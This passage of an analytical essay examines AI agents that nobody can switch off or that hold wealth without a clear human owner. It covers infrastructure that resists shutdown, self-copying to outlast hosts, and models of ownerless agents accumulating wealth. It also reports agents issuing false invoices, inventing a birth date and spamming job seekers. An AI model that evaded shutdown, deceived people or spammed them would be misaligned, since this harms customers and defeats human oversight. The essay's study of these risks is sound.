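These answers give launchers a commercial reason to give up control. A launcher who gives up the keys may attract more deposits than one who keeps them, and can still collect a fee written into the code. Someone would then profit from the agent, but nobody would be able to correct it.

The interviewees were less sure what to do when such an agent goes wrong. A kill switch would help, but customers would then have to trust whoever held it, which defeats the purpose of locking everyone out. One builder warned that it is very difficult to have a kill switch inside a TEE unless the designers planned for it. The builder added that it is also difficult to prove that a stopped agent will not start up again elsewhere.

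Spore.fun, an experiment in which agents create new agents, tried a compromise. If the market value of an agent's token falls for two weeks, the server stops running that agent. No one person decides this, although token holders can in effect decide it together by selling.

Outsiders can also manipulate an agent that its makers cannot access. In Spore.fun, people flooded an agent's X feed with messages about "Betty's token" until its stored memory wrongly recorded the token as the agent's own. An ordinary owner could correct the memory or switch the agent off. On a platform that another interviewee had built, agents published posts that broke the community's norms, and nobody could delete them.

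Interviewees also disagreed about how far the makers had given up control. One thought that a team that keeps an agent running stays legally responsible for it, even for a coin that someone else launched. Three said people could still shut agents down by withdrawing the services that support them, and one of the three expected most of today's agents to fail without their data feeds or model access.

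Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small and that they found many participants through other participants, so the group may share a background. The study shows what these builders say they want, but it cannot show how common their views are. Some participants also have a commercial interest. For example, the one who called TEEs the only workable way to run such agents works for a company that provides decentralised computing.

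Hu and colleagues report that thousands of these agents exist and that they had a combined market value of $10 billion in December 2024. That figure is the price of tokens associated with the agents. Human speculators own most of those tokens, so it doesn't measure money the agents hold. Hu and colleagues also treat Truth Terminal as the first agent of this type, although Nous Research had used it as an example of an AI account that people still operate.

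### How hard an agent is to interrupt

Two of the three researchers, Hu and Rong, later proposed a way to compare such agents. In *Sovereign Agents* (2026), they define "infrastructural hardness" as the degree to which the systems an agent runs on resist intervention, shutdown or collapse. They use "sovereign" in a deliberately narrow sense, to mean that in practice no single party can stop the agent.

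Whether an agent is sovereign depends on where it runs, not on how intelligent it is. Even a crude program that follows fixed rules is sovereign if it runs where nobody can override it. A brilliant agent on an ordinary cloud server is not sovereign, because the cloud company can shut it down. Moving that agent to infrastructure where nobody can override it would make it sovereign, even if its code stayed the same.

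Hu and Rong divide the infrastructure into six layers. From the bottom up, they are cables and data centres, internet protocols, the blockchain, a marketplace that matches programs with independently owned computers, the TEE, and the agent itself. A layer's hardness depends partly on how many independent operators it has, whether the agent alone holds the keys, and whether anyone can change the code. Hu and Rong put Spore.fun near the hard end of the scale. They consider Freysa, an agent that guarded a prize fund while people tried to talk it into paying out, sovereign only over the decision whether to pay.

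They do not rate TEE_HEE, but it shows why a single score could mislead. Its private key was very hard to reach, yet one person could unplug the whole agent. An agent needs all its layers to run, so interrupting it is about as easy as interrupting its weakest layer.

Hu and Rong also argue that responsibility disappears as the layers accumulate. The cable company does not know what it is carrying, the computer's owner cannot see inside the TEE, and the agent's maker no longer has the keys, so each can blame someone else. Hu and Rong conclude that traditional ways of holding people accountable become "categorically inapplicable".

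That goes too far, because a computer's owner can obey an order to switch it off without seeing inside the TEE, and since 2025 it has been doubtful that a TEE keeps the owner from seeing inside. If thousands of hosts in dozens of countries were willing to run the agent, a court would struggle to reach them all, but that is a problem of cost and cooperation. Hu and Rong accept that several parties acting together might stop an agent that none of them could stop alone. They also see some leverage in the agents' need for token markets and paid computing.

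Hardness doesn't measure who benefits from an agent or how much money is tied to it. Truth Terminal ranks below Spore.fun on Hu and Rong's scale because X could have suspended its account, but a token its fans launched peaked at a value of $1 billion.

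## Truth Terminal and Manfred, and who holds their money

Truth Terminal, the AI account on X whose fans launched that token, is the best-known example of an agent with a fortune of its own. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, has said he manages its wallet. Manfred, which appeared in 2026, is supposed to have gone further by forming its own company, but a human seems to have signed for it.

### How Truth Terminal got its money

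Ayrey is an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand who, according to the journalist Burt Helm, likes to tinker with language models. In one experiment he had copies of Anthropic's model Claude talk to each other, and he stored about 9,000 of the conversations on a website. Pirate Wires reports that in one conversation two copies invented a religion based on "goatse", an obscene image from the early web. Ayrey later trained an open-weight Llama model on conversations with a modified Claude. He gave the trained model an X account, which Hu and colleagues date to 17 June 2024.

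Truth Terminal had a few dozen followers until the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen began chatting with it. In July he sent $50,000 in bitcoin. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reported that the money was to help fund the bot's projects, including a token launch.

In October 2024 an anonymous user launched Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), a memecoin, which is a cryptocurrency whose price depends on the popularity of a joke. According to Index.vn, this person sent some GOAT to the bot's wallet, another user encouraged the bot to discuss the coin, and the price rose as it did so. *Terminal Of Truths* (2024), by the wallet-tracking company Arkham, counted 1.93 million GOAT in the wallet in mid-October, worth about $635,000. All GOAT in existence was worth over $300 million, so the bot's wallet held about 0.2 per cent of it. When GOAT's total value later peaked at $1 billion,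 the same share would have been worth about $2 million.

Most of the later fortune came from other memecoins, which people sent in the hope that the bot would promote them. Around the start of 2025 CryptoRank valued the wallet at $43 million, spread over more than 500 tokens. Index.vn gives a total of about $40 million, of which only $1.5 million was GOAT. The wallet seems to have peaked at roughly this level, but nobody could have spent that much. The figures are the number of tokens multiplied by their latest price, and CryptoRank points out that selling the tokens would have nearly destroyed the projects behind them. There seems to be no published valuation for 2026, and the old figures are a poor guide to the wallet's current value because a memecoin can lose most of its value in weeks.

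### Who ran Truth Terminal

Hu and colleagues write that Truth Terminal "independently manages" its X account and its wallet. But Ayrey wrote on X that the wallet "is managed by me", in a statement reproduced in ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*. He promised to transfer it to a trust or similar body, and to leave the holdings alone until there was a transparent way to make decisions about them. Ayrey's account is the better evidence, because he was in a position to know and his admission weakened the appealing story of an AI that controls its own money.

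Ayrey also wrote that the bot composed all its own posts. But in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he told Zarinah Agnew "I select branches", meaning that he chooses among the model's possible outputs and steers towards the more novel ones. Both statements can be true if the model wrote every word and Ayrey sometimes chose which version to use. Choosing among drafts gives a person considerable influence over the result, even if they write none of it. Ayrey doesn't say how often he did this for public posts.

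Index.vn reports that Ayrey discussed spending proposals with the bot and compared the arrangement to the "trust fund of a child star". The comparison fits in that an adult looks after the money, but a child star grows up and can sue dishonest trustees, which the bot cannot do.

Ayrey at first considered a charitable trust, whose trustees would guide the bot's development and "help it mature". He later announced a foundation to manage its intellectual property and the assets in its wallet, ChainCatcher reports. Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future* that Ayrey also sold the bot's holding of another memecoin, Fartcoin, in a private deal, on condition that the tokens be "held responsibly". This sale is the clearest evidence of human control, since Ayrey could sell a large asset on his own terms. CryptoRank's conclusion that humans control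 the wallets of all AI agents is right about Truth Terminal but not about TEE_HEE, whose makers never had its wallet key.

Before the foundation existed, it was unclear who held legal title to the tokens, because donors had sent them to software that could not own anything. Ayrey probably did, though a court might have treated him as something like a trustee because of his public promises. If he completed the transfer, the foundation now holds title. Whoever runs the foundation would then control the tokens, so it matters whether Ayrey can appoint and remove those people.

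Who benefits is less clear. The wallet was meant for the bot's needs, so Ayrey was not openly treating it as his own money. But he also personally held 1.25 million GOAT that other people had given him, worth about $410,000 at mid-October prices. He said he had stopped trading because he knew too much about how the bot worked. Liability is simpler, since anyone harmed by the bot would know to look for Ayrey or the foundation.

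Truth Terminal therefore had a human principal the whole time it was becoming rich. The foundation raises a small version of the worry about inclusion, because money reserved for a program's needs isn't available for people's needs. But as long as humans run the foundation, they can decide what the program needs.

### Who signed for Manfred

On 1 May 2026 ClawBank, which builds financial services for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed a company without direct instruction. JBizNews reports that ClawBank cited the registration of Aineko LLC in Ohio. Manfred had reportedly also obtained a tax number from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), opened an insured bank account and set up a crypto wallet. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* sensibly treats all this as the developer's claim, since most of the coverage repeats ClawBank's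 account.

Even the enthusiastic reports disagree about what part a human played in the filing. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026) says that no human signed the founding documents. Claw Times (2026), also enthusiastic, says that an AI agent may incorporate a company "provided a human co-signs in the initial filing phase". The blog Rentier Digital says that ClawBank's founder, Justice Conder, "filled a form".

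A human signer is much more likely. The IRS form for a company's tax number requires the name of a "responsible party", who must be a natural person unless the applicant is a government body. If ClawBank followed the rules, a person's name is on Manfred's application, probably Conder's.

*Form Your LLC in Claude*, by the business banking company Meow, describes how Claude filed the papers for a Delaware LLC and then applied for its tax number. A person first had to supply a social security number, a driving licence and a selfie, and the software did the rest without further prompts. Manfred's paperwork may well have been done in a similar way, by software working under a human's verified identity.

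Claw Times also says that "the LLC belongs to the agent itself", which cannot be literally true because an LLC's members must be people or legal entities, and Manfred is neither. The most likely owner is Conder or his existing firm, Fraction Software LLC. Aineko could instead have no human owner if its founder used one of Bayern's methods, but those depend on the founder withdrawing, and neither JBizNews nor Claw Times mentions a withdrawal. The state register would probably not show who owns Aineko, because Ohio doesn't require an LLC's founding document to list its members, and the operating agreement is private.

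The bank can close the account, and anyone it has on record as authorised to act for the company can normally do so too. JBizNews and Claw Times don't name the bank or any authorised person. Until ClawBank names them, the public cannot tell who ultimately controls the money.

Conder's later remarks suggest that he still directs ClawBank's agents. When ClawBank announced that two of them had signed a contract with each other for a logo, he told Unchained that he had given them one goal: to find another legal entity and buy or sell something. The agents chose what to trade, but Conder had decided that they should make a deal. If he gives Manfred goals in the same way, he is its principal, however little he supervises it.

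ClawBank also has a commercial reason to stress Manfred's independence. Redwerk's *Responsibility Gap* (2026) reports that ClawBank now sells company formation to customers, who get an LLC or a corporation operated by an agent. One option is an S-corporation, a tax status that American law largely restricts to companies with human shareholders, so at least some of these firms must have human owners. Conder's phrase "zero-human company" refers only to daily operations.

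On the four tests, Aineko would have legal title to any money in its bank account, but Aineko's owner is undisclosed. Conder presumably has practical control, since his project runs the agent. Any profits would go to the company and then to its members, if it has any. The company would be liable for its debts, and whoever signed the forms could be liable for false statements in them. Manfred is fairly good evidence that an AI agent can do most of the work of setting up a company, but poor evidence that the company has no human owner. ClawBank's announcement, as reported, does not show that Manfred has much money.

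### Holding a key and owning property

A private key lets its holder spend tokens, while ownership is a right that a court will enforce against other people. *ChainIT Transaction Truth* (2026), a design for business payments, explains how the ability to spend can be separate from the legal right even inside an ordinary company. Two officers might have the authority to approve a transfer, while other people hold the shares of the key needed to sign it. If the key holders signed without approval, the network would still carry out the payment, but the company would not have authorised it. Under this design, being able to operate a wallet does not by itself give an AI agent any authority.

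The difference matters when tokens are stolen. Suppose an agent has the only key to $1 million in tokens, and a thief tricks it into sending them away. A human owner could sue the thief or ask a court to order a crypto exchange to freeze the tokens. The agent can do neither because it is not a legal person. Its launcher might still have legal title and could sue, but only after noticing the theft. If the launcher is dead or has deliberately abandoned the agent, there may be no one to sue the thief, which makes an ownerless agent with a large wallet an unusually attractive target.

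Contracts are a similar problem. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, wants AI agents to become economic peers of humans, but accepts that they cannot yet make binding agreements without a legal entity to sponsor them. Xu would replace the courts with smart contracts. The customer's agent pays money into a program on a blockchain, which releases the money when the other agent submits cryptographic proof that it has done the job. This could work well for a calculation that software can check, but it would have been little use for ClawBank's logo, because a logo's quality can't be proved cryptographically.

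An agent also needs help to turn tokens into dollars. Banks ask for identity documents that software does not have, and the big crypto exchanges generally do too. A person could sell the tokens for it, but if that person kept the money, the agent would again have no way to sue.

These limits apply even to an agent that nobody can switch off, and most agents can be stopped. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes as a common misconception the idea that a wallet makes an agent autonomous, since the agent's operator can still shut down the server.

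Someone who legally owns a crypto wallet but lacks its key cannot spend the money in it, and a court cannot sign the payment for them. The key therefore matters more than legal title as long as the wealth stays on a blockchain. Title matters more for land, shares or money in a bank, because a registrar or a bank will obey a court.

A legal entity can give an agent much that a private key cannot, including the right to sue a thief. Delaware is considering a company form that, according to Fortune (2026), could sue and hold property at an AI agent's direction. Xu argues that incorporated agents still depend on human directors or beneficiaries. This is normally true, but two LLCs that own each other might avoid that dependence. The agent to worry about would have both such a pair of LLCs and the only copy of its private key, because it could then use the courts and the blockchain without a human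 principal.

### Whether any rich agent is known to be ownerless

Nobody has shown that an agent with substantial assets has no human behind it. Truth Terminal had the assets, but Ayrey managed them. TEE_HEE came closer to having no principal, but only for a week.

Even if an agent really had no human owner, that would be difficult to prove. A blockchain shows every payment from a wallet but not how many people have a copy of the key. An investigator with good evidence that no human had the key would still have to trace the agent's payments to rule out that the person who launched it was collecting the profits.

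The famous cases are also a biased sample. Promoters gain from exaggerating an agent's independence, so a closer look will often find a person with the password. A trading program whose owner has died has no promoter to publicize it, so the lack of a proven ownerless agent is weak evidence that obscure ones like this don't exist.

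## Agents that pay for their own computing, and what they depend on

An agent that everyone has forgotten can keep running only while its bills are paid. Most AI agents rely on a person's payment card for this. Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that sustains itself by acquiring and spending resources, and that plans and acts online without ongoing human participation. Such an agent may still have an owner, but an ownerless agent must be nearly self-sovereign to last, unless someone has left it a very large reserve.

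The definition lists four properties, and agents have demonstrated some of them much better than others. Operational independence means doing tasks without real-time human oversight. Agents can already do this for days at a time, as when they ran 15 online businesses for Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Resource autonomy means acquiring and managing enough money to keep running without a fixed human sponsor. Agents spend money easily, but it is hard to find one whose published accounts show income covering costs.

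Persistence is an agent's ability to move or copy itself to other machines, so that no single party can easily shut it down. Agents in Spore.fun have created new agents, though on infrastructure that people built for that purpose. Adaptive capability is the ability to change strategy or tools when conditions change. Agents do change tactics, sometimes alarmingly, but Qu and colleagues regard reliable self-modification as an open problem, because an agent that rewrites its own instructions can break what used to work.

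They expect an agent to first cover its own costs while still depending on one host, then copy itself to other hosts, and finally update its own code well enough to cope with a changing environment. They accept that nobody has yet built an agent that can do all three. It is doubtful that any agent has reached even the first stage.

### What agents earn

Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which the best agent completed only 2.5 per cent of freelance projects to a professional standard. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the Andon Labs test from December 2026 is a better guide. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each business. All 15 businesses lost money, between $18 and $503 apiece. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, the businesses made 12 sales worth $825.91 in 77 hours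 and lost $2,742 in total, excluding the cost of running the models. Claude made 11 of the 12 sales, mostly energy-code reports for builders and same-day funeral programmes. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but came first because it spent very little.

Most human businesses also lose money in their first three days, so this result doesn't prove that the agents would have failed. But agents lost money or earned little in other tests too. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got a computer, $300 and 72 hours. They earned nothing and cost about $2,800 to run. One, Qwen 3.8, invoiced strangers $12,431 for work it had not done, and the testers immediately voided the invoices. In an earlier Bottleneck Labs trial, *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent took over a working iPhone app for a day, gained five users and lost $447. Barrett Media (2026) reports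 that four radio stations Andon Labs handed over to AI models made a few hundred dollars in total over about six months.

Vending machines are the main exception. Andon Labs put one in Anthropic's office, where the first AI manager gave stock away and turned down good deals. By the end of 2025 the best models could run such a machine at a profit, according to a Japanese summary of the company's own statement (technews, 2026, *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*). But an office vending machine has steady customers, and somebody else provides the building. In April 2026 Andon Labs put AI managers in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, which have to cover rent and wages. Both were still losing money in September.

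### Sovra, a cartoonist that is supposed to support itself

Sovra, which Eigen Labs launched in February 2026, is one of the best-documented attempts at a self-funding agent. It searches the news for topics, draws cartoons that attack big technology companies, and posts them on X. Every six hours it auctions a custom cartoon, and the winner pays in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value against the dollar. It runs inside a TEE on EigenCloud, Eigen Labs' own hosting service.

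The builders' claims about Sovra are inconsistent. The developer wrote in EigenCloud's launch post, *Sovra*, that the agent earned money and paid for its computing without a human intermediary. But the roadmap in the same post listed paying for its own computing as a future step, along with owning its X account and "renouncing ownership". The developer also promised an auction of revenue rights "once earning > spend", which implies that Sovra was then spending more than it earned.

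Two months later, EigenCloud's *From wallet to company* presented Sovra as an agent that "sustains itself financially". Sovra may have reached break-even by then, but neither the launch post nor the April article gives any figures for income or costs. Eigen Labs sells the hosting, so it has a commercial reason to describe Sovra as self-sustaining. It could show whether this is true by publishing the accounts. The software already has a public counter for total auction earnings, but the listed features don't include one for spending.

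Sovra still needs human help, according to the published description of its code. The agent can't work without a key to Anthropic's models and keys to an X account, and it uses other companies' services for pictures, video and voice. Somebody has to open and maintain those accounts. Whoever deployed the agent can also stop or upgrade it with a single command. The crypto research firm Four Pillars describes moving all of Sovra's credentials and wallets into the TEE as a plan, and values the agent more as a demonstration than as a business. EigenCloud's *Building for the Agentic Era* acknowledges that Sovra manages its money within limits set by its developer. Sovra will therefore have a human principal until its builders give up the stop and upgrade commands as well as the keys.

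Sigil, the creator of a rival project, defines an "automaton" as an AI agent that needs no human operator, and sets a harsher rule for it: "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." Tiphis reports in *Surviving as an AI Agent* that Fortune Cat, an agent on the project's cloud service, has paid for its own computing in stablecoins for more than 230 hours, which is still less than ten days. Paying a bill is also much easier than earning the money for it, since anyone can put money in the agent's wallet.

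### A monthly budget

In Qu and colleagues' model, an agent breaks even when its expected income over a chosen period at least equals the combined cost of model use, outside tools, hosting, transaction fees and failed attempts. If its income falls short, the number of months it can keep running is its reserve divided by the monthly shortfall.

One agent has published a ledger with realistic numbers, *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*. In it, samiopenlife reports a budget of $30 a day for model use, or $900 in a 30-day month, and says all the agent's income came from a single job. *Month 11*, a small software project's progress report, lists a monthly server bill of $27.95. Aesthetic Computer, another small project, reports card fees of 2.9 per cent plus 30 cents per payment. Running Unattended, an AI-run company, charges $39 for a guide on its website, *A business with nobody at the desk*.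 An agent with these costs that sold a guide at that price would keep $37.57 from each sale and need 25 sales a month to cover its model and server costs of about $928.

| Agent | Sales a month | Income after fees | Model use | Hosting | Monthly balance | How long $1,000 lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model, heavy use | 0 | $0 | $4,000 | $28 | −$4,028 | 7 days |
| $30 of model use a day | 0 | $0 | $900 | $28 | −$928 | 32 days |
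| $30 of model use a day | 10 | $376 | $900 | $28 | −$552 | 54 days |
| $30 of model use a day | 25 | $939 | $900 | $28 | +$11 | While sales hold up |
| Cheap model, one hour a day | 2 | $75 | $30 | $28 | +$17 | While sales hold up |

The $4,000 is what the Bottleneck Labs agents would have cost on average if they had run for a month. The last row uses the running cost of about a dollar an hour that the Chinese company MiniMax reported for its M2.5 model. An agent that runs for an hour a day on such a model needs only two customers a month, so the first agents to support themselves may well be dull programs that run briefly to send out a newsletter. A busier agent might also support itself. Qu and colleagues mention a LinkedIn post by a builder named Benavides, whose agent reportedly earned about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 blog posts. That income, if it lasted, would nearly cover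 costs of $928 a month.

Neither the table nor the inequality includes advertising, which was probably the largest cost in the Andon Labs test. All 12 sales came through Google Ads. The 15 businesses spent roughly $3,570 in total, or almost $300 per sale, and the average sale brought in $69. Even Claude's businesses spent about $155 per sale to take in $63. At those rates, an agent would lose money even if its model were free. An agent that already has subscribers doesn't have this problem, so a neglected business with regular customers is more likely to survive than a new one.

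### When the owner stops paying

Most abandoned agents stop soon after the payments do. Meridian, for example, runs in a five-minute loop on one of Anthropic's models, and Joel Kometz, an artist, pays the bill, according to a joint article by Kometz and Meridian. If Kometz's card expired and nobody replaced it, Anthropic would eventually refuse further requests. Meridian's files might remain on a server, but the agent would do nothing without a model to read them. The agent with the $30 budget also depends on outside money, since samiopenlife concedes that "Someone else funds the API calls" (the requests to the model).

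Companies don't always cut off a customer as soon as a payment is late. Aesthetic Computer ran up $412.34 in overdue charges with the hosting company DigitalOcean before paying. An abandoned agent might keep running for some weeks this way, but hardly for years.

Even a profitable agent can stop running. Suppose the subscriptions to Fagan's newsletter go into the dead woman's bank account, while the server bill goes to a card that expires in March. The newsletter then goes offline in March. An abandoned agent can continue only if its income reaches the account that pays its bills without needing a person's approval. A crypto wallet can work this way if the host and the model provider both accept crypto. A business bank account with automatic payments can also work, until the bank questions the account.

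The agent also has to survive minor breakdowns, such as an expired domain name or a model that its developer has withdrawn. A simple program has fewer parts that can fail, but a capable agent can repair more of the failures that occur. The agents most likely to keep running are cheap to run, have subscribers who pay automatically, and collect and spend their money in one place. Few deployments today meet all these conditions.

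Few agents registered on blockchains appear to be active. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines agents listed under ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard that lets agents register so that others can find them. It found that 49.5 per cent of registrations were empty placeholders, many of them unreachable. Another 47 per cent were copies of a template that someone had set up and then rarely touched again. Only 0.9 per cent were genuinely engaged. People created many of the listings in batches, so most of these agents probably never had a business. But the template copies were still reachable, so someone was still paying for a server, perhaps without remembering it.

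Andon Labs sells tools for unattended AI businesses. According to technews, the company accepts that large numbers of such businesses would make accidents more likely, and argues that strong automatic monitoring has to come first.

### Models and chips

Model companies have strong control over any agent that rents its model. Anthropic could stop Sovra from working by closing one account. An open-weight model would remove this control, since its developer cannot recall a downloaded copy. But a $28 server could not run a capable open-weight model, so the agent would have to pay for chips instead of model use.

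Whoever owns the chips can still refuse to serve the agent, but one host's refusal wouldn't matter much if markets for anonymous computing became cheap and reliable. Hu and Rong describe networks such as io.net and Render, which pool graphics processors from many independent owners and pay them in tokens for running AI models. Phala combines a similar network with trusted execution environments (TEEs). For now, even projects that promise independence can depend on one person's hardware. Sigil, for example, has announced a purchase of more servers for the cloud where the automatons run.

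According to Qu and colleagues, an agent that copies itself to many hosts can survive if new copies start faster than hosts and authorities shut down old ones. But copying helps only an agent that already earns more than it spends, since two copies of the agent that loses $552 a month would lose $1,104. Qu and colleagues also argue that control by cloud companies and governments affects how common self-sovereign agents are but cannot rule them out. That is probably right, but people's share of the economy depends on how common and how rich such agents become.

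### Payment and identity checks

Identity checks are a strong barrier to any business that uses banks, and they may outlast other barriers. Better models will probably make agents more profitable, but banks want to know who their customers are, no matter how capable those customers are. A human had to open the accounts for Running Unattended before its AI operator could start. Andon Labs supplied each of its 15 businesses with a bank account, a debit card and a way to take card payments.

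Even with those accounts, the agents kept encountering forms meant for people. GPT-6.2 Astra asked for human help 21 times and refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. Claude Fable 5.2 would not enter a false date of birth, while Gemini 4 Neon twice made one up. A check that relies on the applicant's honesty therefore works only if the model is honest. Platforms can also close accounts later. The samiopenlife ledger records a ban from one blogging site and a suspension from another, neither with a stated reason.

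Crypto payments weaken this barrier. Qu and colleagues list OpenRouter among the model services that accept them, and new payment systems such as x402 let software pay without a person approving each transaction. The supporting standards are mostly unfinished. In *Toward Web 4.0*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) count 13 Ethereum standards aimed directly at AI agents, of which only two are final, though developers often use standards that are still drafts. An agent that takes only crypto also can't sell to customers who have none. Governments could make the barrier much stronger by barring hosts and payment companies from serving agents that aren't registered to a person.

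### Customers

Agents have found very few customers so far. The samiopenlife agent bid for several jobs on a marketplace for AI agents and lost every one, and its listing on another site brought no work. Running Unattended had no sales from its first 24 visitors. Its AI operator found that another AI selling similar kits still showed no revenue after about 200 days.

Some people pay these agents out of curiosity. In September 2026 the philosopher Henry Shevlin posted an email from an AI agent that was looking for freelance work to pay for its model use. Conor Bronsdon then commissioned an article from one such agent and described the purchase in *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'* (2026). Novelty can bring in a few such sales, but it won't support thousands of agents.

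Claude's 11 sales are more encouraging for anyone who wants agents to succeed, since builders and bereaved families were buying documents they needed in a hurry. Its businesses turned 1.7 per cent of advertising clicks into sales, against about 4 per cent for a typical business run by people. That gap looks small enough for better models to close. Customers' reluctance is an obstacle today, but it probably won't last. People who want a permit report may not care who sells it, and other AI agents may care even less if they become regular buyers.

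### Doing business without legal protection

An AI agent without a legal entity to act through cannot sue or employ anyone. Luna, the AI manager of Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, chose two full-time workers, but Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs is their formal employer and guarantees their pay. If the company withdrew, the workers would have no employer, so the shop would have no staff.

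Lack of legal protection matters little to an agent that sells $39 downloads, because buyers pay in advance and the agent would not sue over $39. An agent that wants to rent a building, borrow money or sell on credit needs that protection a great deal. The lack of it therefore limits the size of ownerless agents more than it prevents them from existing. Two LLCs that own each other would ease this limit if courts and banks accepted them.

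### Competition from agents with owners

Competition is a weak constraint on ownerless agents today because so few make a profit. If more succeed, it should become one of the strongest. Anyone who notices that an ownerless agent has found a profitable niche can rent an equal or better model and enter the same business. The rival agent's owner can cover its losses in a bad month, fill in an identity form, sign a lease and fix a fault that the agent doesn't understand. As prices fall towards costs, an agent with a small reserve and nobody to top it up is likely to fail first.

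Better open-weight models would narrow the gap in quality, but agents with owners could use the same models and would keep their other advantages. An ownerless agent, however, keeps whatever its rivals pay to their owners, which could help it grow.

An agent with no owner might also face less competition in work that would get an owner fined or jailed. Qu and colleagues expect that an agent built to maximise revenue could drift into crime if crime paid better, and that careful training would make this less likely but not rule it out. The Bottleneck Labs test gives some support to this. Qwen produced false invoices, and Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them so much spam that one recipient complained in public. Neither scheme earned anything, but a more capable agent might have been paid.

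## Two agents compared, one that pays a human and one that reinvests everything

An agent that pays its owner has less left to reinvest, so an ownerless rival in the same business could slowly outgrow it. Scott Alexander's essay on the "ascended economy", in which business gradually loses any relation to human purposes, offers a reason not to worry. The essay follows a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with software, an algorithm-run fund buys it, and it eventually sells batteries only for trucks that carry raw materials. In the extreme case, one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses the robots to produce steel, with no human customers.

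In the same Slate Star Codex essay, Alexander argues that people should be the shareholders of last resort. They funded the first companies, so however many companies own one another, the chain should end with people. He allows an exception for a self-running charity that a rich philanthropist sets up to support mathematical research. If such a charity's preferences guided 0.1 per cent of the economy, human preferences would still guide the other 99.9 per cent, because a non-human agent is only as powerful as its share of the money.

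This is reassuring only if the share stays near 0.1 per cent. Alexander also notes that hedge fund managers get very rich by taking a cut. A fund with no manager to pay would therefore have an advantage even if it were no more skilled than its rivals, and a fund with no investors to pay would have a larger one.

### The growth model

Suppose two agents run equally good businesses and earn the same return, r, on their wealth. The return compounds continuously, so a return of 20 per cent turns $1,000 into $1,221 after a year, and a return of 100 per cent turns it into $2,718. The owned agent pays a share p of its returns to its owner, who spends the money. The ownerless agent pays nobody, but it loses d percentage points of return each year because it has worse access to banks, courts and customers. The two fortunes then grow at these rates:

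- owned wealth: (1 − p)r
- ownerless wealth: r − d

The ratio of ownerless to owned wealth grows at pr − d, the difference between the two growth rates. The ownerless agents' share of total wealth therefore rises whenever pr, the owners' spending as a percentage of their wealth, exceeds the handicap d.

With a return of 20 per cent, a payout share of 25 per cent and no handicap, an owned agent that starts with $1,000 has about $20,100 after 20 years, and its owner has spent about $6,400 over that time. The ownerless agent has about $54,600. Most of the difference is the growth that the $6,400 would have produced if it had stayed invested.

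If ownerless agents start with 0.1 per cent of all wealth, the ratio of their wealth to all other wealth is 1 to 999. That ratio has to grow 999-fold before they hold half, which takes 6.9/(pr − d) years, where 6.9 is the natural logarithm of 999.

| Return (r) | Payout share (p) | Handicap (d) | Yearly growth of the odds | Years from 0.1% to half of all wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 0 | 1.25% | 553 |
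| 20% | 25% | 0 | 5% | 138 |
| 20% | 25% | 3 points | 2% | 345 |
| 20% | 25% | 6 points | −1% | Never |
| 100% | 25% | 0 | 25% | 28 |
| 100% | 25% | 6 points | 19% | 36 |
| 100% | 5% | 0 | 5% | 138 |

The starting share matters much less than the handicap. If the starting share were 0.05 per cent, ownerless agents would need only 14 more years to reach half in the 138-year case. At a return of 20 per cent, a handicap of 6 points is enough to reverse the trend, and the odds then halve every 69 years. With the same payout share and handicap, ownerless agents increase their share only if returns exceed 24 per cent.

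Nobody has measured the handicap. For today's agents it is probably far more than 6 points, since most of those in public tests lost money. The model therefore describes a later period, when ownerless agents can run ordinary businesses almost as well as owned ones. It also assumes that no owned agents become ownerless and that nobody takes over an ownerless one.

### Who survives in markets

An ownerless agent can gain power this way without wanting it. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that markets select firms by their realised profits, whatever the firms were trying to do. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon the only travellers still moving are on that road, although none of them knew it was the right one. Ownerless agents might similarly start with many different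 spending rules, depending on what their launchers had in mind. After enough time, the agents that happen to reinvest everything would hold most of the group's wealth.

Cowen and Pearson have a similar worry in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* (2026). They expect the agents that value capital most, and have the fewest other goals, to end up with the most capital. They also mention an agent that wants only to read Proust and would spend its money on the computing it needs for reading. Such an agent has no owner, but its reading is a kind of consumption, so it would grow more slowly than an agent that spends only to expand.

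An agent can also survive by luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, and each pair plays until the first winner's lead is gone. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. If people abandon enough agents, a few could last for decades without being especially good at anything.

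Milton Friedman made the best-known version of the selection argument in 1953. He argued that a business that behaves as if it were maximising its returns will prosper and have the means to expand, while one that does not will shrink unless somebody puts in more money. Neither his argument nor Alchian's settles what happens when two equally profitable businesses save at different rates, which later economists worked out for investors.

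Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, studied equally patient investors who choose how much to save, and found that those who predict most accurately prosper most. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, also allowed patience to differ. In their model, who survives depends only on how accurate investors' beliefs are and on their discount factors, numbers between 0 and 1 that measure how much a benefit next year counts compared with the same benefit now. Attitudes to risk make no difference in the long run.

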